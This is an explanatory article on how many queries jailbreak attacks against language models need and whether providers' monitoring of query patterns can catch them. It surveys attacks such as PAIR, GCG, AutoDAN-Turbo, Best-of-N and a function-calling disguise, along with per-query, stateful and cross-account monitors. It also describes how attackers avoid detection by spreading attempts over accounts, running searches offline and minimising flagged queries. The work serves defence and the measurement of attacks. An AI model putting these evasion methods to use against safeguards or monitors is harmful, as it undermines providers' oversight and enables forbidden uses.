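# How many queries jailbreak attacks need, and whether monitoring of query patterns can detect them

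## What a jailbreak attempt looks like to the provider

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell online access to large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text. The companies' policies forbid some uses, such as help with weapons or breaking into computer systems, and they train their models to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is a request, or a series of requests, that gets a model to answer anyway. Jailbreaks became widely known in early 2023 through prompts that people wrote by hand for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and shared online. Researchers have since automated the process, and a program can now write, send and revise attempts on its own.

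Automated attacks often make many queries to the model they are attacking (the target model, which includes its safeguards). A query is one request and its reply. The company that runs the model (the provider) receives every request, so it might notice an attack while it is still failing if it examines the queries together.

### Refusals and classifiers

The first safeguard is the model's own refusal, a reply that declines the request. After a model has learned to write, its developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour, which teaches it to refuse some requests. Refusals are still unreliable, though less so than before. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one request in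 twelve, and attackers reword their requests after a refusal, which a fixed set of tests does not reproduce.

The second safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that reads the request or the reply and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is high enough, it flags the query as suspicious and may also block the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that reads only the input and one that reads only the output. The output classifier reads while the model is still writing, so it can cut an answer off partway. It deals with many known universal jailbreaks (those that work on many different harmful requests), and the input classifier can block attempts to get round it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a successor system in which a classifier reads each output together with the conversation that led to it, because an attacker can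 disguise an answer so that it looks harmless by itself. The system also saves computation by running its more computationally demanding classifier only on content that a lighter one has already flagged.

Where both safeguards are present, a jailbreak has to pass both. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of such defences, put this as a pair of conditions. Write P for the prompt, R for the reply and G for the harmful goal. The attack succeeds when

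Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true,

where Assess is the classifier's decision and Judge is a test of whether the reply serves the goal. If the classifier reads the output, R takes the place of P in the first condition. When the classifier blocks, the system puts a stock apology in place of the reply. An attacker may therefore be unable to tell a block from an ordinary refusal, whereas the provider knows which safeguard acted.

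### What the attacker can learn

The number of queries an attacker must send depends largely on whether they can inspect the model's internals. With white-box access, the attacker has these internals, usually because the developer has published them, and can calculate on their own machine how a change in wording would shift the probability of a harmful answer. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and read the model's reply.

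Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, sorted 17 methods by the access they need. Twelve need only black-box access, four need white-box access and one falls in between. The models they attacked are old, but the division still holds, and it explains why so many attacks proceed by trial and error. A black-box attacker can't calculate which change will help and has to try one and look at the reply. In one method that Chu and colleagues tested, a second language model scores each reply and a third uses the scores to write the next attempt. A partial answer gives such a program more to work with than a flat refusal does.

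Some black-box attacks, however, involve no search. Three of the twelve methods are prompts that people had written by hand and posted on a public website, and an attacker can send these unchanged. White-box attacks can leave just as little for the provider to see, since a prompt tuned on one model sometimes works on another, and the second model's provider receives only the finished prompt. A monitor can use only the visible queries, which are those that the target model's provider receives and can log. Published figures do not always count the same thing, and some include work that no provider could observe.

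### Ten queries in a log

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and are kept for up to 30 days by default. The company also holds account and usage data. The table below shows what a similar log might contain for an invented attack. The attacker wants one answer that the provider's policy forbids, and uses a program to write variants of the request. A classifier scores each query from 0 to 1 and flags any that score 0.5 or above.

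| Query | Time | Account | Request, in outline | Reply | Refusal or block | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | A | The forbidden question, asked plainly | Declines | Model refuses | 0.93 | Yes |
| 2 | 14:03 | A | The same question, reworded | Declines | Model refuses | 0.88 | Yes |
| 3 | 14:04 | A | Reworded again | Declines | Model refuses | 0.71 | Yes |
| 4 | 14:06 | A | The question in a new setting | Harmless generalities | None | 0.42 | No |
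| 5 | 14:07 | A | Slight variant of 4 | Harmless generalities | None | 0.44 | No |
| 6 | 14:09 | A | Slight variant of 5 | Begins to answer, then stops | Classifier blocks | 0.90 | Yes |
| 7 | 14:31 | B | Slight variant of 6 | Declines | Model refuses | 0.47 | No |
| 8 | 14:32 | B | Slight variant of 7 | Vague answer | None | 0.41 | No |
| 9 | 14:34 | B | Slight variant of 8 | Vague answer | None | 0.38 | No |
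| 10 | 14:35 | B | Slight variant of 9 | The forbidden answer | None | 0.36 | No |

Query 10 gets the harmful answer, yet its score is the lowest in the table. The log does not mark the answer as harmful because the classifier that might have flagged it did not. The rows are easy to interpret together, though. Account A collects four flags in six queries and then stops sending queries. Twenty-two minutes later, account B appears, and its first request is nearly identical to A's last.

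Each of these signs can also have an innocent cause. A novelist or a security engineer may reword a refused question several times, and a company testing its own product may send thousands of nearly identical requests in an afternoon. A monitor has to distinguish these users from attackers using the same few columns of data.

The provider doesn't always have these columns. OpenAI lets approved business customers choose zero data retention, which keeps their prompts and replies out of its abuse monitoring logs. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safety systems compatible with this arrangement judged each interaction individually. For such a customer, a classifier could have scored all ten queries as they arrived, but nobody could have compared query 7 with query 6 afterwards. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a remedy that lets automated systems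 look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives jailbreaking as one of the reasons, because an attack can consist of hundreds of slight variations on a single prompt and becomes visible only across many requests. Customers in regulated industries objected. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible ones can use some of these models without retention until a version with customer-controlled storage is ready. Real-time classifiers still cover that traffic.

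Providers can keep flagged material much longer. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer's chat as violating its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

### Four spans of monitoring

A single-interaction filter is the narrowest kind of monitor. It examines one request and its reply, perhaps with the earlier turns of the same conversation. It can act immediately and needs no stored data. In the invented log, it stops query 6. It lets query 10 through, and would have done so whatever the attacker had sent before. Wang and colleagues distinguish filters that examine single words, whole prompts or replies, and full conversations. Even a filter that reads the full conversation can't use what it saw there once the attacker opens a new one.

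Wider spans require a stateful monitor, which keeps a history of earlier queries and uses it to judge new ones. The history may cover one session (a run of queries that the provider can tie to one conversation or login) or one account. Microsoft runs this type of monitor on its Azure OpenAI service. Classifiers score the prompts and replies, and a second stage scores the customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. Recurring jailbreak attempts raise that score because they suggest intent. Microsoft then runs an automated review, sometimes adds a human one, and emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain before Microsoft suspends access. This process is too slow to stop an attack that takes 33 minutes. A provider can also act on an account's record during a conversation. OpenAI says it has trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for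 users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. In the invented log, an account monitor could reasonably raise an alarm (that is, decide to act) against account A after the third query or the sixth. Account B has one refusal and no flags, so its own history would not justify an alarm.

To connect B with A, a monitor has to examine several accounts together, for example by measuring how similar their requests are. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, argues that analysing each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over sessions and accounts. This is a company's argument for a product, but independent evidence supports it. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack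 that splits a hacking task among accounts, and a monitor that read one context at a time caught it only a fifth as often as earlier attacks. The monitor was a small and by now dated model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems, but the cause probably does, since no single context contained all the evidence. *Magnet* (2026) similarly concludes that harmful capability can build up across one user's separate sessions through subtasks that each look benign.

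The widest span is all traffic in a period, such as a day. The monitor tests whether the day's queries as a whole differ from ordinary ones, without trying to identify an attacker. Ten jailbreak queries among a million would not be noticeable in this comparison, but a campaign of several hundred thousand might be. So might a jailbreak that thousands of people had copied from the same forum.

### Does the alarm come before the first harmful answer?

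An alarm after query 10 is still useful, because the provider can close the accounts, repair the weakness and perhaps inform the police. But the attacker already has the answer, and the provider cannot take it back. The main test of any monitor against any attack is therefore whether it raises the alarm before the first harmful answer, which in the invented log means by query 9.

Researchers often measure only whether a monitor flags an attack at any point, which is easier than flagging it in time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested both in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They collected about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email. In the harmful transcripts, they marked a window from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent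 email at message 25 and finishes mailing out stolen data at message 68, so a flag at message 1 would have been premature and disruptive, and one at message 71 would have been too late to be useful. On decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful from harmless transcripts well, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Yet all 17 monitor configurations were poor at placing their first flag inside the window. A language model wrote much of the material, including the simulated tool output, so the exact figures may not transfer to real traffic. Still, the gap between detecting an attack and detecting it in time is large enough that a detection score should count for little without a measure of timing.

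The chance of detection then depends heavily on the attack's query budget, the number of queries it uses or is allowed. Suppose that a filter flags one attack query in twenty and that the flags are independent. An attacker who sends two queries has just under a 10% chance of being flagged, while one who sends 200 is practically certain to be flagged several times. Assuming independence favors the defender, because variants of a prompt that gets past a filter tend to get past it too. But 200 similar requests are conspicuous even if the filter flags none of them. A long search also gives slower checks time to finish.

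None of this helps against attacks that use only one or two queries. The provider has no earlier query to compare a single query with, the account may have no history, and the first query the provider sees may be the one that succeeds. Only a single-interaction filter can stop it. These attacks don't require much skill either, since the attacker may have copied the prompt from a website or tuned it on another model.

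Finding a universal jailbreak may take a long and conspicuous search, but each later use may take only one query. Providers can sometimes still detect these later uses. Brown and colleagues gave a team of testers two months to defeat their cross-account monitor, and were surprised to find that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same attack on different accounts.

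## Counting the queries an attack makes

Researchers who publish a jailbreak attack usually report how many queries it needed. That figure can differ by a factor of thousands from the number of rows the attack would leave in a provider's log. Some researchers count work done on the attacker's own machine, some leave out failed attempts, and some start counting only after a long preparation.

### What counts as one query

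An attack program often uses several models, only one of which is the target. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that collects jailbreak approaches in a library and draws on them in later attacks. At each attempt, one model writes a request, the target replies, and a third model scores the reply. The paper counts only the queries to the target, which is the count that the target's provider needs. Counting all the model calls would give a figure about three times as high. The helper models in the main tests were openly available, so an attacker could run them privately and no provider would see those calls. If an attacker rented the helpers from another company, that company would also have a record of the calls to them.

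A budget stated in rounds can also mislead, because one round may contain several queries. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) attacked image classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories) and counted both rounds and queries. One black-box attack succeeded after about 11 rounds on average, but those rounds contained 63 queries.

Some safeguards run the model several times for one request. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence that makes up to about 20 slightly altered copies of each request, runs the model on all of them and returns a reply that agrees with the majority. The provider pays for every run, but a monitor should count one query because the attacker sent only one.

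### Averages, caps and judges

Liu and colleagues compared their program with two earlier automated attacks, PAIR and TAP. They allowed each attack 150 queries per harmful request and averaged the query counts of successful attempts only. They note that including failures would have raised the averages for PAIR and TAP, which failed more often and so reached the limit more often.

We can estimate the size of this effect from their results against Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model from 2023. PAIR succeeded on 13.8% of requests and AutoDAN-Turbo on 36.6%. The estimate assumes that every failed attempt used all 150 queries.

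| Counting rule | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Average over successes (reported) | 88.6 | 13.8 |
| Average over all attempts (estimated) | about 142 | about 100 |
| All queries divided by successes (estimated) | about 1,025 | about 274 |

AutoDAN-Turbo needs less than a sixth of PAIR's queries according to the reported figures, but about 70% as many when all attempts are counted. The 70% is a rough estimate because the program stops when its own scoring model gives a high enough score, while a separate judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. Some failed attempts will therefore have ended before the limit.

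Both kinds of average are useful to a defender. The average over successes indicates how many queries a monitor can observe before an attack succeeds, though an average of 14 could include many attacks that succeed in three. The other two rows indicate how much traffic an attacker produces, and failed attempts can also set off an alarm.

The query cap also affects the average, because it turns slow successes into failures. Suppose an attack would succeed on five requests after 5, 10, 30, 100 and 400 queries. With a cap of 500, it succeeds on all five and averages 109 queries per success. With a cap of 150, it succeeds on four and averages about 36. With a cap of 20, it succeeds on two and averages 7.5. A researcher could make the attack look faster by giving up sooner, so the average is hard to interpret without the cap and the success rate.

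Query counts can be hard to reconcile even within one paper. In an appendix table, Liu and colleagues report success rates at increasing query budgets, and PAIR's rate against Llama-2-7B-chat stops rising at 20 queries per request. Another table gives an average of 88.6 queries for PAIR's successes, which is difficult to explain unless the two tables count queries differently.

The count also depends on who or what judges whether the attack has succeeded. Robey and colleagues list several judges in common use, including a search for a set phrase at the start of the reply, a second language model, a trained classifier and human reviewers. They found that a model given a badly garbled request often replied that the question was not valid, and several judges are known to class such replies as jailbreaks. If an attack program uses such a judge to decide when to stop, it will record a small number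 of queries without having obtained a harmful answer.

The same attack needs more queries against some targets than others. PAIR's average over successful attacks ranged from 28 queries against a 2023 version of GPT-4 to 89 against Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model. All the models in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024, and a provider can't adjust the figures for stronger safeguards by multiplying them all by the same factor, because safeguards can affect some attacks more than others. When Eykholt and colleagues trained an image classifier to resist attacks, a white-box attack needed 21 queries instead of 7, but a black-box attack went only from 63 to 72, a difference within the margin of error.

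### Queries that no provider receives

The largest gap between a published budget and a provider's log comes from offline queries, which the attacker runs on a model in their own possession. GCG, a gradient-based method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is the standard example. It produces a piece of text that the attacker adds to a harmful request. With the default settings, it goes through 500 steps and tests 512 candidate texts at each, so it makes

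500 × 512 = 256,000

evaluations. Robey and colleagues give the same total, as the approximate number of queries GCG needs to produce one such text.

GCG needs white-box access, so the attacker runs all of these evaluations offline, and the provider of a commercial model may receive only the finished prompt.

But transferred prompts often fail. In Liu and colleagues' tests, prompts that GCG had tuned on four open models succeeded on 22% of harmful requests against GPT-4 Turbo and 15% against Gemini Pro. At 22%, an attacker would need four or five prompts on average for one success, if each prompt succeeded or failed independently. Prompts from the same source probably tend to fail together, so the real number may be higher, though still far below 256,000.

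A table in Liu and colleagues' appendix compares PAIR and GCG at a budget of 125 queries per harmful request. As the caption states, PAIR's queries go to the target, while GCG's are run on open models. The comparison is reasonable as a measure of effort, but the target's provider would see 125 queries from PAIR and perhaps one from GCG.

Some attacks mix the two. Eykholt and colleagues describe a case in which researchers sent many emails through Proofpoint, a company that scans mail for spam. Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the email headers, and the researchers used those scores to train a copy of the model. They could then search the copy for weaknesses. Proofpoint could have seen the emails that supplied the training data, but not the search.

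Eykholt and colleagues use such cases to argue that researchers too readily assume attackers have unlimited, unobserved access. They say an attacker has to probe the real system, where the operator can watch for it, unless the model has leaked or runs on the attacker's own device. They accept that monitoring does not help against an attacker who arrives with a finished input. Their argument is strongest for private systems that an attacker can't download, such as a hospital's model for detecting improper access to records. It is weaker for language models, because anyone can download an open one and practise on it. How many queries to the target this saves depends on how well the results transfer to it.

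### Finding a jailbreak and using it again

Liu and colleagues report that AutoDAN-Turbo needs 87% fewer queries than PAIR and TAP. Across eight target models, its successful attacks took 6.7 queries on average, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP. These figures come from a test stage, after AutoDAN-Turbo had built its library of approaches.

Building the library took far more queries. The program first practised on 50 harmful requests, then went through the 400 requests of HarmBench, a public test set, five times. The appendix covers this second stage up to 50,000 queries, or 125 per request. The total may be higher, because five passes with a limit of 150 attempts per request in each pass would allow up to 300,000.

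A fair count spreads the cost of finding over the uses. If F is the number of queries spent on finding, r the number needed for each use and n the number of harmful answers obtained, then the average per answer is

F/n + r.

If F is 50,000 and r is 6.7, an attacker who wants one answer needs about 50,007 queries, and one who wants 400 answers needs about 132 queries for each. The average falls below PAIR's only after about 1,090 answers. An attacker with a single question would therefore need far more queries with AutoDAN-Turbo than with PAIR if they had to build the library themselves.

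Liu and colleagues note that an attacker can skip building a library by loading an existing one. The library also works on models other than the one it was built on. They built a library of 21 approaches by attacking Llama-2-7B-chat, which an attacker can run privately, and used it unchanged against Gemini Pro. It succeeded on 48% to 64% of requests, depending on which model wrote the prompts. In that arrangement, all the building happens offline, so F is zero in the log of Gemini Pro's provider, which would show only the uses of the library.

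The formula therefore needs two versions of F, one for the attacker's total effort and one for the part visible to a given provider. The total matters for judging who has the resources to carry out the attack, but only the visible part matters for monitoring. That part may be in a different account, or with a different company, from the account eventually used to ask the harmful question.

Whether computation is done once or repeatedly also affects comparisons between attack and defence. Robey and colleagues compare GCG's 256,000 queries with the 20 or fewer model runs of their defence, and conclude that the attacker does most of the computation. But the attacker makes those queries once to produce a text that they may reuse, whereas the provider makes the extra runs on every request, including harmless ones. At 20 runs per request, the provider has made 256,000 runs after 12,800 requests.

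### The cost of a flagged query

Visible queries also differ in what they cost the attacker. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, made this point about image classifiers, such as those that social networks use to keep out pornography. An upload that the classifier passes costs the attacker almost nothing. If the classifier flags it, the site may slow the account down or suspend it, and the attacker then has to obtain another. They write the cost of an attack as

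cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number that the classifier flags, c₀ the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the additional cost of a flag. They assume that c_flagged is much larger than c₀. The invented log in the previous section contains ten queries and four flags. If a flag costs 100 times as much as a query, that attack costs 410 units, of which the flags account for 400.

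Earlier attacks on image classifiers were designed only to reduce the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five of them and found that a security system would flag at least half of each attack's queries, and 84% in one case. The attack that needed the fewest queries used 328, of which a security system would have flagged 244.

They then redesigned several attacks to avoid flags, which reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The redesigned attacks made more unflagged queries, and the size of the increase varied widely between attacks. One made 2.1 to 3.4 times more queries than the original (the paper gives this range once for unflagged queries and once for all queries). Against a commercial detector of sexual images, it needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172. The detector's operator does not penalise such images, so this test shows that the attack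 can avoid flags but not what an attacker would gain from avoiding them.

Another attack gained much less, reducing flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 while needing 350 to 1,400 times more unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues consider this worthwhile only if a flagged query costs the attacker roughly 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, which they think may be realistic where flags lead to the loss of an account. Because these costs are hard to know and vary between systems, they recommend that researchers report both the total and the flagged count, so that others can apply their own cost estimates.

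Some experiments count only the queries that get flagged. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) uses the social network X to show why unflagged queries matter too. The example assumes that X allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after ten violations. An ordinary attack, with half its queries flagged, would lose its account after about 20 posts. An attack designed only to avoid flags might make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, but the unflagged ones would use up about 400 if the attacker opened a new account each time they reached the daily limit. Making all the unflagged queries from one account would take almost 14 months.

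Salmani and colleagues therefore give every unflagged query a weight of 1 and every flagged query a weight of c*, which is at least 1. At c* = 1, the measure is the total number of queries. As c* grows without limit, only the flags matter. They designed attacks that can be adapted to the value of c*, and report improvements of up to 40% over earlier attacks in some settings. For a provider, this means that rate limits and penalties for flags work together. If flags carry heavy penalties but ordinary queries are barely limited, an attacker can send more ordinary queries to trigger fewer flags.

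Both studies attacked image classifiers, so their figures do not apply to jailbreaks, but their reasoning does if flags have consequences. If a provider judges each query separately and never adds up the flags, c_flagged is close to zero. Jailbreak attackers have more trouble avoiding flags, though, because a chatbot's reply often doesn't show whether a query was flagged, whereas the image classifier's answer did.

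### What a budget must state

Before a defender can compare a published budget with a monitor's alarm rule, the budget must state:

- how many requests reached the target's provider, with offline queries and calls to helper models listed separately;
- the cap on queries, the success rate, and the spread of counts over all attempts as well as over successes;
- the judge of success, and the rule that tells the attack to stop;
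- the target model, its version and the safeguards that were active;
- the visible cost of finding the jailbreak, the cost of each later use, and the number of harmful requests it worked on;
- how many visible queries were flagged, and by which classifier.

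## Measured budgets, from one query to hundreds of thousands

Reported jailbreaks have taken from one query to 800,000. Much of this range comes from how the attacker works. Some attackers send a finished prompt, some use each reply to write the next attempt, and some try random variants until one works. The target also matters, because a model that relies on its own refusals usually takes far fewer queries to jailbreak than one behind a strong classifier.

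Most tests described here use public lists of harmful requests, such as AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The attack success rate is the share of those requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer. Papers use different judges to decide whether an attack succeeded, so small differences between their success rates mean little.

### One query

In the simplest attacks, the attacker puts a harmful request into fixed wording and sends it once. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested five kinds of wording on seven small open models, with 50 prompts of each kind per model. The success rate was 7.7% for plain requests, 8.0% for prompts that claimed to cancel the model's instructions, 14.0% for role-play, 53.4% for hypothetical or fictional framing, and 62.3% for requests in disguised spelling or code.

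These rates are probably too high. The judge counted partly harmful answers as successes and rated only 2.6% of all replies fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet compared its verdicts with human ratings, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm. The differences between wordings are more informative than the rates, since the most successful wording worked about eight times as often as a plain request under the same judge.

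A single query can also jailbreak large commercial models. *Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses function calling, a feature that lets developers connect a model to software tools. The attack disguises the harmful request as part of an exchange between the model and a tool. With one query per request, it succeeded on 78.7% of the requests in one test set and 87.5% in another, averaged over six commercial models. GPT-5.4 was the most resistant, but the attack still succeeded on 66% and 71% of requests. Most of the six models now have newer versions, which may respond differently.

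The attack works only through the developer API, because users of an ordinary chat window cannot define tools. The provider would log only one request, but that request would contain the whole disguise. A filter that checks the tool descriptions as well as the user's message therefore has all the information needed to recognise the attack.

### Two to ten queries

The full version of the function-calling attack tries again if the first query fails, using up to nine queries per request. It succeeded on 99.7% and 98.3% of requests in the two test sets, with averages of 1.48 and 1.37 queries. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.01 to 2.18.

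Liu, Wang and colleagues averaged over all requests, including those on which the attack failed. Their results confirm this, because a weakened version of the attack that never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had an average of exactly nine queries there. The averages are low mostly because the first query often succeeds, not because failures were left out. If the full attack's first query succeeded as often as the one-query version did, the remaining requests took between three and four queries on average.

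The averages also depend on the score at which the attack stops. It stopped at the first reply that the judge scored at least 60 out of 100. When Liu, Wang and colleagues raised this threshold, the attack made more queries and succeeded less often.

A low average doesn't always indicate an effective attack. Crescendo, which starts with a harmless conversation and moves towards the harmful request in small steps, averaged 4.8 and 4.4 queries in the same tests because it stops early, and it succeeded on only 38% and 49% of requests. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, it used seven queries every time and always failed.

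Results can depend more on the target model than on the attack. CC-BOS, which searches for successful rewrites of the request in classical Chinese, averaged 2.1 queries against Gemini 3 Flash on JailbreakBench and succeeded every time. Against GPT-5.4, it averaged 41.6 queries and succeeded on 36% of requests.

Additional safeguards also lengthen attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues combined several simple defences on Claude Sonnet 4.5, including a reminder to behave safely and a limit on reply length. The function-calling attack's success rate fell from 98% to 78%, and the average number of queries rose from 1.4 to 3.5. For CC-BOS, success fell from 90% to 44% and the average rose from 11.5 to 38.8. The defences stopped neither attack but made both more visible. An instruction to check the whole exchange for hidden intent reduced the function-calling attack's success rate to zero on GPT-5.4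 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to 20% on Gemini 3 Flash, but left it at 84% or more on the other three models.

Several other attacks need about ten queries. *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on eleven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The paper's own attack, SLIP, uses the target model as its helper and works towards the harmful answer over several turns. It averaged 7.9 queries per successful jailbreak. X-Teaming, in which several helper models plan and adapt a conversation, averaged 9.5. ActorBreaker, which hides its aim in a harmless-looking story, averaged 11.7. On AdvBench, the three attacks succeeded on 95%, 92% and 82% of requests, averaged over the models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, and none of the three succeeded on more than 61% of requests against it.

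The counts in the comparison differ from the number of queries the provider would see. The counts for X-Teaming and ActorBreaker include calls to helper models. SLIP's count includes calls to a small model that repairs the format of replies, but leaves out calls to its judge. SLIP also begins with a preparatory exchange that the attacker makes once per target and reuses for every harmful request. An attacker with a single question would have to add the queries in that exchange to the 7.9.

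### PAIR and its twenty queries

PAIR, one of the best-known automated attacks, uses a helper model to rewrite the request after each refusal. TAP works similarly but follows several rewrites at once and drops the unpromising ones. In Kulshreshtha and colleagues' comparison, TAP needed 26.4 queries per successful jailbreak and PAIR needed 35.3. PAIR's figure is higher than the twenty queries in the title of the 2023 paper that introduced it, Chao and colleagues' *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*.

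Different ways of counting queries could explain most of this gap. Kulshreshtha and colleagues included calls to the helper model and attributed PAIR's high figure to them. If the helper makes one call for each query to the target, 35.3 calls correspond to about 18 target queries, which is close to the original claim.

The targets and query limits also differ. In the AutoDAN-Turbo tests described in the previous section, PAIR's successful attacks averaged between 28 and 89 queries to the target alone, under a limit of 150 that gave slow attacks time to succeed. PAIR also does poorly against some newer models. On AdvBench, Kulshreshtha and colleagues found that it succeeded on 49% of requests against GPT-5.1, 8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4% against Claude Opus 4.5. A typical PAIR success may still take twenty queries, but most attempts against the two Claude models would fail.

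The choice of judge can change PAIR's measured success rate more than the choice of target model does. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models, allowing PAIR at most nine replies per request. They used a simple judge that counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and a stricter one that rates how specific and convincing the answer is. Against Llama 2, PAIR scored 88% with the simple judge and 8% with the strict one. Its strict scores ranged from 8% to 34% across the three models.

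The gap was even larger for an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages, which scored 96.0% under the simple judge and 2.7% under the strict one. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the selected answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

### From 5 queries to 40

To measure how much a larger budget helps an attacker, researchers have to run the same attack on the same target with different query limits. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, with limits of 5, 10, 20 and 40 queries to the target. Their attack, JSB, runs six parallel searches that together start from four different approaches. A judge model scores how compliant, specific and complete each reply is, and a helper model uses these scores to revise the request or change approach.

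On five small open models, JSB succeeded on an average of 84.4% of AdvBench requests with a limit of 10 queries. At the same limit, TAP reached 72.6%, AutoDAN-Turbo 59.6% and PAIR 58.8%. Raising JSB's limit to 40 queries increased its average success rate by only 2.4 percentage points, to 86.8%.

Part of this flattening comes from the attack's stopping rule. Like AutoDAN-Turbo, JSB can stop at an answer that its own judge accepts but the independent judge rejects, and a higher query limit doesn't help in those cases. Tan and colleagues recalculated the results with different stopping scores. At the usual setting, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of requests and used 8.9 queries on average. A stricter setting raised the success rate to 90.6% and the average to 13.0 queries. The strictest setting averaged 22.3 queries without raising the success rate further. The stopping rule thus accounts for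 about three percentage points, and most of the flattening appears to be real.

For these models, a query limit would have to be very low to make much difference. About 97% of JSB's successes within 40 queries came in the first 10. A monitor that raised an alarm only after 20 similar queries would be too late for nearly all of them.

Results varied more across commercial models. With 10 queries, JSB succeeded on 78% of requests against GPT-4.1 mini, 66% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 19% against Claude Haiku 5.5. A larger budget helped most against Claude Haiku 5.5, where success rose from 14% with 5 queries to 31% with 40. Nearly four in ten of the successes at 40 queries needed more than 10.

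The test covered only 100 requests, so a few lucky answers could shift these proportions, and all three commercial models are lightweight versions. But the pattern makes sense, because when a model refuses reliably, the requests that can still succeed need more attempts, which gives a monitor more queries to examine. Against a weakly protected model, the attacker has usually finished before the query history is long enough to be useful.

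The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. On the open model Vicuna, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it had up to 25 attempts and DeepInception had one. When both had at most five attempts, rewriting trailed by 50 points. This change also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the smaller budget may not be the only cause.

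### Repeating a request thousands of times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same request can therefore get a refusal on one occasion and an answer on the next. An attacker can exploit this without any helper model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

At p = 0.01, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of success.

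Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 50 harmful requests that they did not reword. The model answered none of the requests when they sent each one once, but when they sent each one 100 times, the strict judge found a harmful answer for 50% of the requests and the simple judge for 100%. Some replies were incoherent or off topic, and more replies also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Even so, a single refusal from this model was weak evidence that it would keep refusing.

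Best-of-N jailbreaking is a more effective version of the same idea. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made small random changes to the way a request was written, such as its capitalisation, and sent up to 10,000 variants. The attack stops if a reply is harmful, but doesn't otherwise learn from the replies.

With 10,000 variants, the attack succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. These models date from 2024, so the rates are not estimates for current models.

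Most successful attacks needed far fewer attempts than the limit allowed. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of successes came within the first 100 variants, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. For text requests, the success rate after 500 attempts was 3.5 to 22 times as high with random changes as with repeating the request unchanged.

A variant that has succeeded once is also unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful prompts, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would need about five queries on average to repeat a success. Reusing a Best-of-N prompt still takes fewer queries than finding one.

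An accurate judge is critical in long runs. A judge that wrongly counts one harmless reply in a thousand as a jailbreak would almost certainly report at least one success over 10,000 replies, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues therefore reviewed by hand every output their judge flagged as a possible jailbreak.

#### How success grows with the number of attempts

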